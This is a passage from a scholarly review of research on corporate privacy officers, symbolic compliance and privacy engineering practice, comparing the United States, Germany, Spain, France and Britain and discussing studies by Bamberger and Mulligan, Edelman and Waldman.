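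Detailed rules also seem to have discouraged people from thinking about the underlying problem. One officer had discussed security with customers in Germany and Spain. The German law's security provisions were about ten bullet points long, and German customers asked many detailed questions. The Spanish rules were much longer, but Spanish customers typically wanted only a promise to comply and had no interest in seeing the security document.

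In another example, lawyers had debated the privacy implications of a cloud service at length. The business staff considered the matter closed when they heard that the data would be stored in a European data centre, but engineers in India, Egypt, Chile and the United States could still access the data.

These two accounts are the most direct evidence in the study that vague law makes companies think harder. The comparison of customers is especially useful because the same person dealt with both groups. But it is one person's impression, and German customers may have cared more about security for other reasons.

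Detailed rules did not make Spanish enforcement predictable. Companies that dealt with the public described the regulator as political and believed that consumer groups and unions used privacy complaints to gain leverage in unrelated disputes. Companies in heavily regulated industries thought an inspector could always find some obscure violation. These companies faced a lot of uncertainty, but a privacy officer could do little to reduce it. Under Hickson's theory, an officer who expects a fine whatever the company does would have little power.

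The Spanish companies' complaints resemble those of the American nursing homes and complicate the division of countries into "ambiguous" and "rule-bound". But privacy officers are not neutral judges of the groups that complain about their employers, so some of the complaints they considered opportunistic may have been justified.

Officers' positions also varied within Spain, though all worked under the same law. Those at companies that dealt with the public were slightly more senior. Some of them met the regulator before launching products and saw a good relationship with it as part of their value to the company. Resource dependence theory would predict this, because the officers were securing the approval of a powerful outsider.

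Privacy officers at technology companies made the most effort to get involved in product design. One recalled that he or she had to reopen a finished product in 2007 to make it comply, and afterwards asked the research department to include privacy from the first stage. The two companies with the broadest view of privacy both had close American connections. At one, a senior executive had come from an American company that already had a chief privacy officer.

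As in Germany, publicity gave officers some of their best arguments. A Spanish DPO hired after a complaint said the chief executive worried less about the $30,000 fine than about the newspapers.

### France

French privacy officers worked under a regulator, the CNIL, that tried to settle most questions itself. "In the end, it's the CNIL that decides," said one officer. It had more employees than any other data protection authority in the study. Companies had to notify it of their databases or get its permission, depending on how they planned to use the data. Its instructions could specify sentences for a consent form or list the permitted data item by item, such as last name, first name and gender. Another officer preferred broad categories because the lists always left something out, which put the company in breach.

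A company that was unsure could ask the CNIL, and the officers did so anywhere from once a month to once a year. One officer described a company that wanted to use data in a new way. The CNIL told it which parts of the plan were acceptable, and the company wrote the answer into its contract. This may have worked as well for the people whose data it was as advice from an in-house expert, but it gave the company less reason to employ one.

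From 2004, a French company could choose to appoint an in-house correspondent, known as a CIL. In return, it no longer had to send the CNIL many of the usual notifications, and it got quicker answers to its questions. The CIL lacked a German DPO's protection against dismissal and seldom felt free to report the company's misconduct. One lawyer said CILs were careful about how much they told the CNIL, in case it carried out an audit.

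Few of the French privacy offices had more than one or two people working full time on privacy. More than half of the officers had other duties, and some spent as little as 15 percent of their time on privacy. More than a third of the companies had no company-wide privacy officer or had only just appointed one. An officer who had started early remembered being "alone in the desert", with no clients and no boss.

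Yet several of these officers said they stopped things. One had told many project teams, "No, it's not possible." Another sometimes had to announce in meetings that the company would not do what somebody had proposed. A recently appointed CIL sent senior managers two or three formal alerts a year and said the company fixed each problem within a month. At another company, the privacy officer had to see every central project before it could pass its first stage.

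These accounts are better evidence of authority than a seat in senior management, because a clear rule can give even a junior officer firm grounds to refuse a project. Bamberger and Mulligan compared countries mainly by the officer's rank, staff and access to the board, and by how far privacy had spread into the business units. Counting the projects that officers stopped or changed might have shown a smaller gap between France and Germany, or none.

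The table sets out the main differences between the four countries in Bamberger and Mulligan's 2013 article.

| | United States | Germany | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of law | Broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices, with statutes for some industries | Comprehensive statute that left companies much to interpret | Detailed rules, including on security | Registration or approval of databases, with detailed guidance |
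| Enforcement | FTC cases and long consent orders | Mostly advice, with fines rising | Large, public fines, often over formal requirements | Mostly consultation, with inspections and published sanctions increasing |
| Outside pressure | Advocacy groups, press, breach notices | Works councils, press, breach notices | Consumer groups, unions, press | Little from organised groups, more from the press |
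| Legal protection of the officer | Generally none | Strong | None | Optional post with weak protection |
| Officer's place in the firm | Senior management, with trained staff in business units | Senior management with access to the board, often with staff in business units | Mostly the legal department, with little access to the board | Small central office, often part time |

### Why ambiguity might have helped

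Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation depends on who has to interpret the law. A company knows its products and data better than a regulator does, but if it has to interpret the law itself, it needs an expert who can combine that knowledge with a sense of what outsiders will accept. The expert has to see projects early to be useful, so the company makes the post a senior one and places trained staff in its business units.

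A broad duty also lets each company organise this work in its own way and change it as technology changes. Under detailed rules, a company risks treating the prescribed steps as the goal. The Spanish cloud customers, who stopped worrying once the data was in Europe, are a good example.

In the interviews, German DPOs consistently said they could comply with the law and did, while French and Spanish officers often said nobody could. A French DPO who had worked in all these countries suggested that the officers were not "speaking of the same thing", and that the answer depended on "whether you view compliance as a process or as the outcomes". To the Germans, compliance meant running a sound program, much like a company's ethics program. French and Spanish officers were more likely to measure it against each formal requirement, and a company could always miss one of those.

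The remark supports the idea that the two kinds of law produced different ways of thinking. It also means that the Germans' confidence is poor evidence of their results. Brightsleep could review every plan to share data, record each review and still approve the sale of its users' locations to advertisers. It would have followed its process perfectly without protecting its users' privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that they did not design the research to analyse how well any company or country protected privacy.

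Mulligan and Bamberger also never claimed that ambiguity was the only influence. In the 2013 article it is one of three main influences, along with publicity about companies' failures and outside groups that have a say in what privacy means. In their IAPP post on why German practice resembled American practice, they stressed human dignity, works councils, fines and breach laws. They came closest to mentioning ambiguity when they observed that German DPOs had to help work out what privacy meant.

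### Britain

The publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's book lists Britain among the five countries but does not describe its regulation as either ambiguous or rule-bound. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that British privacy leads ranked lower in management than their German and American counterparts. Privacy also played a much smaller part in British companies' decisions.

Britain does not fit the ambiguity argument well. Bamberger and Mulligan cite the legal scholar Francesca Bignami, who says Britain and Germany relied more on self-regulation than other parts of the EU did. By that argument, British companies should have needed people who could interpret the law about as much as German companies did. Britain was also early to adopt privacy impact assessments, a tool such people use, and the first European handbook on them appeared there in 2007.

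One interviewee said that large British companies hired specialist law firms instead of keeping an expert in-house, and were willing to spend a lot on them. But the same interviewee had seen large German companies hire law firms too, so this can't be the whole difference between the two countries.

Britain could still fit the narrower claim that vague law helps only if executives fear enforcement. Showing that it does would require evidence that British executives had less to fear than German ones. Such a difference is far from obvious, because regulators in both countries mostly gave advice.

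### What else differed

Germany's law was more detailed than Section 5, and it created the DPO's post and protected whoever held it. A German officer who stood up to management may have been relying on that protection rather than on skill at interpreting vague duties. Some German officers said their legal independence was an important source of their power. American CPOs had no such protection, so strong officers can evidently exist without it, but it may still have mattered in Germany.

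Bamberger and Mulligan say that different combinations of influences can lead to similar practices. Lawsuits, advocacy groups and the FTC might have strengthened American privacy officers, while a protected post and works councils strengthened German ones. If so, the two countries could have developed similar privacy offices for different reasons, and vague law might have been essential in only one of them. Bamberger and Mulligan also doubt that regulation can do much against a company's financial interests unless a country has strong civil society groups or a real risk of litigation.

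Bamberger and Mulligan accept that the differences between countries may also come partly from how open each traditionally was to self-regulation. A country where companies and officials are used to negotiating may write broader laws and also listen more to in-house experts. If that habit is what gave privacy officers their influence, another country could copy the broad law without its own officers becoming influential.

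Company size is harder to assess. Bamberger and Mulligan describe it as the one feature their companies shared, but "large" covers a wide range. Many of the German DPOs' peers worked for some of the country's biggest companies. A global manufacturer can afford hundreds of people with privacy duties and probably has more American customers and competitors than a Spanish utility.

German and American practices may also be alike because German officers copied the Americans. German DPOs told Bamberger and Mulligan that they had used their resources and independence to build a role modelled on the American CPO. French and Spanish officers were trying to do the same with less money and influence. They learned about American practice at conferences and through professional associations such as the IAPP. If so, Germany is not really a separate case of broad law producing a strong privacy office.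 Broad law might explain why German officers had the means to copy the Americans, but so might their protected status.

### How much five countries can show

Bamberger and Mulligan discuss at least ten conditions that might affect a privacy officer's power:

- how broad the legal duties are
- whether the regulator consults companies
- how visible its enforcement is
- breach-notification laws
- advocacy groups
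- works councils
- the officer's legal protection
- professional networks
- the ethical ideas attached to privacy
- national attitudes to litigation and self-regulation

Suppose that none of these ten conditions had any effect, and that a coin toss decided whether each one was present in each country. Each condition would have a 1 in 32 chance of being present in Germany and the United States and absent from the other three countries. The chance that at least one of the ten would match the officers' strength perfectly is about 27 percent, or about 48 percent with only the four countries in the 2013 article. National laws are not decided by coin toss, but a perfect match in so few countries is weak evidence that a condition matters.

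The comparison also cannot show which of two conditions matters if both match the outcome, because they are present and absent in the same countries. Statistical methods don't solve this problem. An equation with a constant and four separate conditions can fit any set of results from five countries exactly, leaving no data to test it. Comparing five countries can rule out some simple claims, such as that privacy officers need legal protection to become powerful, or that heavy fines are enough to make them so. It cannot separate the effect of vague law from the other influences.

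The usual remedy is to look for more comparisons within each country. Bamberger and Mulligan noticed that Spanish officers' attitudes varied with their industry, but warned that the sample was too small to generalise from. Changes over time are more informative, because a country's history and labour law stay much the same from one year to the next. German officers, for example, gained influence while the statute stayed the same.

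Something similar was starting to happen in France, where the rules were much more detailed. The CNIL increased its surprise inspections and audits by half in 2012, and a 2011 law allowed it to publicise them. In 2010, the press had widely covered its public warning to the tutoring company Acadomia. One company's privacy officer discussed the reputational risk with the chief executive and got money for automatic audits and for pop-up messages in the comment fields of its software.

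The French officers credited much of their growing influence to enforcement and publicity, which suggests that both can help an officer even where the law leaves little to interpret. But the CNIL was also replacing some of its notifications with simpler rules that companies applied themselves, so French companies had to work out more on their own while also having more to fear from the regulator.

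## Fieldwork on symbolic compliance

A company that must interpret the law itself may choose a reading that suits it. Bamberger and Mulligan thought this freedom let privacy officers protect customers better than the statutes did. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers used a similar freedom under the laws against job discrimination, and reached a much gloomier conclusion.

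In Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, organisations help decide the meaning of the laws that regulate them, and courts and regulators then adopt their interpretation. The result can be symbolic compliance, in which employers create plenty of policies and offices but change little about how they treat people.

### From an unclear statute to a legal defence

Edelman (2016) set out the theory in her book *Working Law*, and *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) retells it stage by stage before applying it to privacy. The first stage is an ambiguous statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion and national origin, but it doesn't define discrimination or explain how to avoid it.

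Personnel managers and company lawyers then tell executives what the statute means. In Edelman's account, they present it mainly as a risk of lawsuits. This gives executives a reason to listen, but it replaces the goal of equal treatment with that of avoiding lawsuits.

To reduce the risk, companies wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast about two of Edelman's earlier papers, says that employers responded to civil rights law in many ways. The responses that succeeded in showing effort became standard. Some of them helped employees, but a company could also hire a diversity officer with no power or run a grievance board that rejected every claim.

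The next stage is managerialization, in which companies recast a legal duty as a matter of ordinary management. An employee who thinks her boss passed her over because of her sex takes her complaint to a company officer, and the officer's colleagues investigate it under the company's own rules. The employer's own staff therefore decide what the law means in most disputes. Managers also began to talk about "diversity", which could include differences in dress or communication style as well as race and sex, and to defend it as good for profits.

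If the employee sues anyway, the company's lawyers can cite the grievance procedure as evidence of good faith. Other employees never sue, because they assume a company with such a procedure must be obeying the law.

Finally, judges accept the structures as evidence that the employer complied. In 1986 the Supreme Court suggested that a good enough grievance procedure could help protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment. In 1998 it created a defence for employers that had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use their procedures. Grievance procedures, which employers had first adopted as a guess at what the law required, thus became part of the law.

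### A thousand court opinions

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the last stage on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of policies and procedures that an employer had not discriminated.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* to ask who won. The researchers had taken every fiftieth case from more than 51,000 opinions in a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure, such as grievance procedures, employee handbooks and plans for layoffs. A judge "deferred" to a structure by treating it as evidence of fairness without asking whether it worked, or in spite of strong evidence that it didn't. If the judge examined the structure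 even briefly, the students did not count it as deference.

In one of their examples, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in her case was the alleged harasser, and it didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but remarked that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

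A court in Mississippi looked more closely at how an employer had applied its policy. A power company had refused to promote a woman, citing its rule against employing relatives. The judge ruled for her after finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that her promotion wouldn't even have broken the rule as written.

On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion and scrutinised 0.42, so they did not really examine about half the structures they weighed. Employees won at least part of their case in 43 percent of the opinions, but employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge deferred. Krieger and colleagues controlled for the type of claim, the employee's resources and the judge's politics. To their surprise, deference was linked to a larger drop in employees' success when the judge was liberal.

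These results don't prove that deference caused employees to lose their cases. The researchers couldn't measure how strong each employee's evidence was, and a judge who already thought a claim was weak might have mentioned the company's policy as another reason to reject it. Court opinions also don't show how much discrimination took place, because most complaints never reach a judge, though some employees may have given up because their employer had a procedure.

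Edelman and colleagues report that judges deferred most often when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motive. This is the finding most relevant to privacy, because customers in a privacy dispute are often in the same position. They can rarely see what a company does with their data, and neither can a regulator without technical staff and access to the company's systems.

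### Posts that lasted and programs that worked

Edelman's account suggests that compliance staff are part of the problem, but other research on the same law is more favorable to them. In *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, Kelly and Dobbin traced employers' responses from 1961 to 1996 and found that active federal enforcement in the 1970s, together with uncertainty about what counted as compliance, led employers to hire antidiscrimination specialists. The argument about privacy officers is similar, although this hiring took place in a different field and well before anyone had the title of CPO.

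The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, but the programs survived and turned into diversity management. So a vague law that is enforced can create internal advocates who outlast the enforcement, though they may have to change what they advocate to stay useful to the company.

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly asked in 2006 which programs put more women and minorities into management. Making specific staff responsible for the result raised diversity more than training did. According to Krieger and colleagues, the effective measures included agreements with the federal government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little, and may have harmed some minority groups.

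The study is a good reason not to dismiss every compliance office as merely symbolic. It also suggests that such an office needs a measurable target. An employer that has promised the government a certain number of women managers can't keep that promise by running a training course, because anyone can count the managers. Privacy officers seldom have a target like that. A company can count the employees who finished its privacy course much more easily than the customers whose data it used in ways they would have refused.

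### How Waldman studied privacy compliance

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to privacy. For *Designing Without Privacy*, he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, as well as 14 lawyers at private firms. He found about a third of the interviewees through snowball sampling, and others through a mailing list and by approaching strangers at technology conferences. All but one asked for some anonymity. The article draws on those who had worked for high-tech companies, including Google, Facebook and some start-ups, and Waldman warns that they don't represent all engineers or lawyers.

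For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman interviewed privacy professionals at industry conferences, surveyed and interviewed vendors of compliance tools, attended product demonstrations and webinars, and read trade journals. He relied partly on webinars and articles because people may try to make themselves look good when answering a researcher's questions, whereas in a webinar they are talking to one another. In his 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, he argues that compliance routines can lead even employees who care about privacy to help collect more data.

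### Risk to whom?

Under the GDPR, companies are supposed to weigh the risks that their use of data poses to people. All the privacy professionals and lawyers Waldman asked about this knew it. But a deputy general counsel in Silicon Valley told him that many of the risk programs he had seen dealt more with risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and having to testify before Congress. A partner at a large law firm agreed that the programs often turn into this.

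Considering the risk to users can lead to a different decision than considering the risk to the company. If Brightsleep secretly sold its users' bedtimes, the users would bear a large risk and the company perhaps a small one, because people might never find out. An officer who had learned to estimate only the company's risk could approve the sale.

Waldman accepts that talking about fines gets executives to take privacy seriously and gives privacy staff a say in decisions, but he objects to how they use that influence. His theory is therefore more compatible with Bamberger and Mulligan's than it first appears. Both theories predict that an uncertain legal threat will raise the privacy officer's standing, but they differ on whether customers benefit.

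Eleven of 13 compliance professionals, when asked, agreed with a New York executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." The GDPR requires records, and a regulator can hardly check a decision that nobody wrote down, so the remark is less cynical than it sounds. The log becomes symbolic compliance when a company offers it in place of a defensible decision.

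### Training, reviews and software

Privacy training at the companies in *Designing Without Privacy* was often brief. Eleven interviewees told Waldman that privacy had come up only when they joined. A web designer remembered a five-minute talk, and another employee remembered a five-minute video about sensitive information. Some companies had no privacy questionnaires for designers, and others had them but never used them.

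Google's designers had to get approval from a dedicated privacy team. But several former employees said the team concentrated on whether hackers could break into a product. One remembered a manager announcing that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Three interviewees had the impression that the team didn't want to get in the designers' way.

The law-firm lawyers who wrote companies' privacy policies weren't writing for customers. One said she wrote them for the FTC, because "They are the only people who read them." Few of the lawyers talked to the engineers who knew how the product used data. They usually got their information from the company's own lawyers or its chief technology officer.

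A market had also developed to supply the paperwork. Waldman describes software from Nymity that offered a ready-made privacy program of policies, procedures and templates. AuraPortal sold a "GDPR Accelerator" that promised compliance "in record time". Another vendor said its product would cut the cost and effort of preparing for audits. Consultants would interpret the law for a company or even act as its privacy lead. Vendors gain by stressing the danger of fines because frightened companies buy more software.

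Some of this software probably does protect people. The GDPR gives individuals the right to see their data and, in some cases, to have it erased, and a large company can't show or erase data until it knows where the data is. A program that searches the company's databases for a customer's records is therefore useful, even if it is marketed only for audits. A template that produces a finished impact assessment before anyone has examined the product is much harder to defend.

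### Google's assessment

The independent assessments under FTC consent orders were meant to provide an outside check. Waldman read the public version of Google's first assessment under the order that followed Buzz. The assessor wrote, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, that Google had a process for identifying foreseeable privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. The assessor also relied on a description of the program from Google's management to conclude that Google's privacy controls were working effectively.

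The assessment was dated June 22, 2012, less than two months before the FTC announced its fine against Google over Apple's Safari browser. The public version of the assessment had parts blacked out, so the assessor may have done tests that readers can't see. But readers could learn very little from it about whether Google's privacy staff had changed any products.

### Why vagueness invites paperwork

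In Waldman's view, privacy law combines vague aims with precise procedures. The GDPR calls for "data protection by design", but the official guidance, which he found close to circular, was that companies that put privacy at the forefront of product development would be well placed to respect the principles of privacy by design. The FTC requires "adequate" disclosure but has never defined the word. The duties to keep records and complete impact assessments are fairly clear. A busy company will naturally follow the procedures it understands and may come to treat them as its whole duty.

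Companies also get to interpret the law first. An investigation or court case can take years, and by then an industry may have settled on a standard form that a judge would hesitate to call inadequate.

This criticism fits best with clear rules about conduct, such as a ban on selling location data, which a company can't satisfy by documenting the sale. It doesn't favour checklist rules like those in Spain and France, because Waldman's evidence counts against procedural rules at least as much as against vague ones.

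The parallel with privacy is weakest at the last stage of Edelman's theory. To show that regulators had begun to accept symbols as compliance, Waldman points to a complaint in which the FTC mentioned that the online toy shop Toysmart displayed a privacy seal. But the FTC was suing Toysmart at the time, so the seal had done little to protect it, and paperwork hadn't protected Sears or Eli Lilly either.

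His better evidence is that the FTC often judges data security by industry standards, and that its 2019 settlement with Facebook still let assessors rely entirely on documents from the company. He acknowledges that it was too early to tell how far the process would go because the GDPR had only recently taken effect.

### Leading officers and ordinary design teams

The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed described trained staff in the business units and privacy checks built into product development. Several of the engineers Waldman interviewed had never met a privacy officer, which does not necessarily contradict the officers' accounts.

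The accounts differ partly because the researchers interviewed different kinds of people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading officers, while Waldman interviewed engineers from companies of all sizes, including start-ups where executives gave privacy little thought. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same companies, and the interviews took place about eight years apart. The engineers' accounts therefore do not prove that the nine officers exaggerated.

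The officers and engineers also saw different parts of a company. A chief privacy officer can persuade the board to adopt a strict policy, appoint 300 people to carry it out and honestly report both, while an engineer three levels down hears nothing about it. And if the officer at Brightsleep persuades executives to drop a feature before any engineer starts on it, the engineers may go on believing that the privacy office never does anything.

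Waldman presents his findings as a sign that the officers' vision had not yet spread through their companies, and he doesn't doubt the officers' sincerity. But his interviews undermine one inference from Bamberger and Mulligan's work, that an officer's high rank and freedom to design a program are enough to protect customers.

They also offer some support for strong enforcement. A former general counsel said that lawyers and executives had cited the "fairly low risk" of an FTC case as a reason not to press engineers to change a design. But engineers at companies that had been through a severe regulatory order could describe specific ways they built privacy into products. One of them said, "No one wants to be the one who's responsible for that happening again."

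Waldman withheld the names of these companies, so nobody else can check how their orders differed from Google's. He concluded that orders demanding specific changes, with top managers committed to them, worked better than orders that merely required a "comprehensive privacy program". This supports the part of the original argument about enforcement but not the part about vagueness.

### What practitioners would answer

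Privacy officers can reply that their reviews do change products, and point to the German and French officers who could stop projects. One of Waldman's own interviewees, an engineer at a sharing-economy company without a privacy checklist, thought a checklist "could have helped us avoid some problems".

Bamberger and Mulligan also use the word "managerialization", but favourably. They mean that privacy becomes part of how a company runs its business, so that managers consider it alongside cost and performance while a product is still being developed. The alternative they had in mind was the older practice of leaving privacy to a lawyer who saw the product when it was finished.

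The same change can deserve either the praise or the criticism. Suppose Brightsleep starts judging product managers partly on a privacy score. A score based on how many outside companies receive users' locations gives managers a reason to share with fewer companies, while one based on completed assessments only gives them a reason to complete more assessments.

### How to recognise an empowered officer

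A researcher could test whether Brightsleep's chief privacy officer has any power by comparing each proposal, as it reached the officer, with the product the company launched. If dozens of proposals came out of review unchanged, the review was probably a formality. Most of what a company publishes about its privacy office can't settle this, because Brightsleep could have a chief privacy officer, yearly training and an assessment on file for every project whether or not the officer had any power.

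A low number of refusals is harder to interpret, because product teams may learn what the officer will reject and stop proposing it. In that case, engineers should be able to name something they left out and explain why. Messages from the time can help show whether they dropped it because they expected the officer to reject it or because it was expensive to build.

When the officer sees a project and what happens after a disagreement also matter. An officer who can hold up funding has more power than one who receives the finished app a week before launch. If executives can overrule the officer, someone should be able to find out who did and what reason they gave. The officer's position a year after blocking a profitable deal is also revealing, particularly if product teams have stopped inviting the officer to their meetings.

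The best evidence would come from an outside assessor recording what Brightsleep's app sends from users' phones before and after a review, rather than from the company's description. If the officer had refused to let the sales team share locations but the app was still sending them to an advertiser six months later, the refusal was symbolic, no matter how senior the officer was.

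## Studies of engineers and designers

If Brightsleep's privacy officer decides that the app must stop sending locations to an advertiser, an engineer still has to remove the code that sends them. Premise 3, that officers' authority changes products, therefore depends on engineers who, like several of Waldman's, may never have met the officer. Other researchers have interviewed privacy engineers and designers, surveyed developers in many countries, and watched programmers handle personal data in a laboratory.

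### How a duty reaches the code

The GDPR requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs for its stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Suppose Brightsleep wants to add an alarm that goes off at sunrise, so it needs to know roughly where each user is.

Lawyers usually make the first decision, which is how to interpret "needs". For *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures in the Process of Data Privacy*, Klymenko, Elahidoost and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 privacy professionals in legal or technical jobs. "Legal interprets everything," said a privacy engineer at an American media company. If Brightsleep's lawyers define the purpose as working out when the sun rises, the user's city is enough. If they define it as "improving our services", almost any data could seem necessary, and the duty no longer restricts much by the time engineers hear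 of it.

Somebody then has to turn the legal interpretation into a requirement. A software architect at a German company told Klymenko and colleagues that this job started with the project owner, who had to bring the right people together. An engineer can follow an instruction such as "store the city, not the coordinates, and delete it after a day", and a tester can check it. If the instruction is only to "comply with data minimisation", the engineer has to repeat the lawyers' work without their training.

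Designers and engineers choose how the app gets the user's location. They could ask users to type in a city or have the app read the phone's exact position. Reading the exact position is easier for users but gives Brightsleep far more data than it needs. An engineer might also add an advertising company's ready-made code, which could collect the coordinates by default. *Encoding Privacy* (Grover, 2022), a conference draft, cites research showing that developers tend to keep the default settings of such code and often don't know what it collects. Brightsleep can therefore fail to meet its duty at this step without anyone deciding to ignore it.

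Samarin, Narla and colleagues interviewed 27 privacy engineers in the United States for *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (2025). Nearly all of them spent a significant part of their time on privacy reviews and advice. They read design documents and feature proposals, looked for risks and suggested changes. One also checked afterwards that the product team had made the changes. Without that check, a reviewer could approve a document that says an app collects the user's city when the app actually collects coordinates.

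Product managers or executives decide when to launch, and a deadline can undo the earlier work. Grover describes a team that began in September 2019 to build an opt-out under a new California privacy law, for an app with about 500,000 daily users. The team didn't know what counted as "selling" data, whether to offer the opt-out outside California, or whether to audit it afterwards, and the lawyers' guidance kept changing. Soon the main aim was to have something in place when the law took effect in early 2020, so the team cut features and met the deadline with a version that it doubted was compliant.

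### Privacy engineers and champions

Irit Hadar and colleagues studied how software architects and developers thought about privacy. *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (Yao, Cheng and Guo, 2026) summarises their finding that developers relied on the language of security, which narrowed privacy to threats from outside. A Brightsleep engineer who thought this way would encrypt the users' coordinates and consider the job done. Encryption makes the coordinates harder to steal, but it doesn't stop Brightsleep from collecting coordinates it doesn't need, or its own sales team from using them.

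The lawyers and engineers whom Klymenko and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what the GDPR means by "technical measures". Some thought the term covered anything that reduced the company's risk. Others thought of particular tools, often encryption, one of the few technologies the GDPR names. One privacy architect wondered whether using more advanced techniques would earn a company any credit with regulators. Another interviewee said a company was in a "foggy environment" if enforcement was unclear as well.

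Klymenko and colleagues call the people who work between law and engineering "go-betweens". They include DPOs, who tend to know more law than engineering, and privacy engineers, who tend to know more engineering than law. Bamberger and Mulligan expected a vague law to create this kind of work. But go-betweens don't necessarily make the final decision. An engineer at a large American technology company said that the choice to adopt advanced privacy techniques came from "high up".

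A privacy engineer's department affects what he or she can change. Those in legal departments told Samarin and colleagues that they could easily invoke regulations but had trouble getting technical changes accepted. Those in engineering departments could influence designs more easily but found it harder to get the lawyers' approval. Many also had to persuade product managers who wanted to launch quickly or collect more data. One described the conflict as "almost like a political struggle".

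Several of these engineers had taken a concern straight to executives and won changes in policy or more resources. A strong CPO could make that easier by giving engineers an ally among the executives. The CPO would also hear about designs while there was still time to change them.

Samarin and colleagues provide better evidence of what privacy engineers do than of how much they achieve. The researchers used LinkedIn and referrals to recruit people who considered themselves privacy engineers, and half of the interviewees worked for organisations with at least 100,000 employees. Their managers mostly judged them informally. Some interviewees said their success was measured by the absence of privacy incidents, which is hard to credit to any one person.

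Some people promote privacy without having it in their job title. Mohammad Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 "privacy champions", members of software teams who argued for privacy and could influence decisions about it. The champions relied on informal conversations, meetings about privacy, support from managers, and contact between legal and product teams. According to Yao and colleagues, the champions also struggled with competing priorities, poor tools and colleagues who didn't value privacy. The study by Tahaei and colleagues describes how champions work, but it can't show how often they succeed because it only included people who already had some influence.

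A champion resembles the part-time privacy staff whom leading CPOs had placed in business units. But a champion may have volunteered, so the work can stop when that person changes jobs or has a busy month.

### Designers with little power

Designers decide what an app asks its users for, so they could be useful allies for a privacy officer. Yao and colleagues interviewed 12 designers who cared about privacy, including five found through articles they had published. Many were frustrated by how little influence they had, even though they should have been more likely than most designers to make a difference.

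One designer worked for an online shop whose managers debated how to build a cookie banner, which asks visitors to accept tracking, and decided to "only do the minimal". Other designers lost control when they handed their work to developers. A designer at a digital agency said developers sometimes replied that they couldn't build a feature as designed because they had to collect certain data or make users sign in through another service.

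The designers had ways to argue for privacy, but these depended on other people agreeing. One consultant asked clients why they needed users' birthdays, and told them how angry she had felt when a café demanded her phone number and she then received many text messages. Another designer wrote privacy principles into the design brief so that developers would see them later.

A specific legal duty gave an argument to one designer who had almost no authority. The designer's employer had recruitment software that sent emails with no way to unsubscribe, and the team leader knew about this and did nothing. The designer began to push back after learning that people in some countries could sue over it.

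This is a problem for the claim that vague law helps internal advocates. A senior privacy officer may gain influence because executives need someone to interpret the law, but a junior designer can't credibly claim to know what "necessary" means. The online shop's designer found the GDPR hard to use because it came with no good examples, whereas guidance on making websites accessible to disabled people showed both good and bad designs. Vague law can therefore strengthen the officer while weakening allies such as designers, unless the officer gives them something more definite to cite.

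### Privacy climate

An organisation's privacy climate is what its employees believe it expects of them when they handle personal data. They form this belief from written policies and from what managers discuss, tolerate and reward. If Brightsleep had a strict privacy policy but promoted whoever collected the most data, the promotions would probably influence its engineers' beliefs more than the policy would.

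*Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022) draws on interviews with 30 practitioners in nine countries. Most didn't use standard privacy methods, and the interviews suggest that their behaviour depended more on their organisation's culture.

Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 362 people in 23 countries, including product managers, developers and testers, for *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*. Organisational culture shaped privacy practices among the respondents more than regional law did, according to Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) in *From Regulation to Engineering*.

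That could still be consistent with Bamberger and Mulligan, who traced differences between privacy offices partly to national law, because a company's culture can spread the influence of one country's law to staff in another. The leading American officers' internal rules applied worldwide, and the GDPR binds many companies based outside Europe. A developer in India might follow a policy that was written in Munich and shaped by German law. Indian law would then predict little about the developer's approach to privacy.

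Prybylo and colleagues also found that people whose company had a CPO were more confident in its privacy measures, but having a CPO was not linked to better privacy outcomes. Symbolic compliance could produce this result, since a CPO with no power might still reassure the staff. However, the comparison groups companies whose CPO has no power with those whose CPO can stop a launch. The result is therefore evidence that the post alone achieves little, but weaker evidence about officers with real authority.

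Ayalon and colleagues tried to measure how a law might affect developers through the workplace climate. Between March and June 2020 they surveyed 156 developers in the United States, about 60 percent of whom worked for organisations that operated only in North America. The developers rated statements about how much the GDPR had changed things, whether management was sincere about privacy, what a good system should do, and how often they used certain privacy practices.

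In the researchers' model of how the answers were related, a developer who rated the GDPR's importance one standard deviation higher reported about 0.70 standard deviations more privacy practices, other factors being equal. The rating was also linked to practices indirectly. Developers who thought the GDPR important tended to report a better climate (0.456), those in a better climate had more favourable attitudes to privacy (0.414), and those with such attitudes reported more privacy practices (0.353). Multiplying the three figures gives an indirect effect of 0.067, about a tenth of the direct one. The climate had no significant direct link with practices.

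The large direct effect may come partly from the wording of the questions. One statement used to gauge the GDPR's importance was "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information." Collecting less information is itself a privacy practice, so agreement with the statement is probably related to the practices respondents reported.

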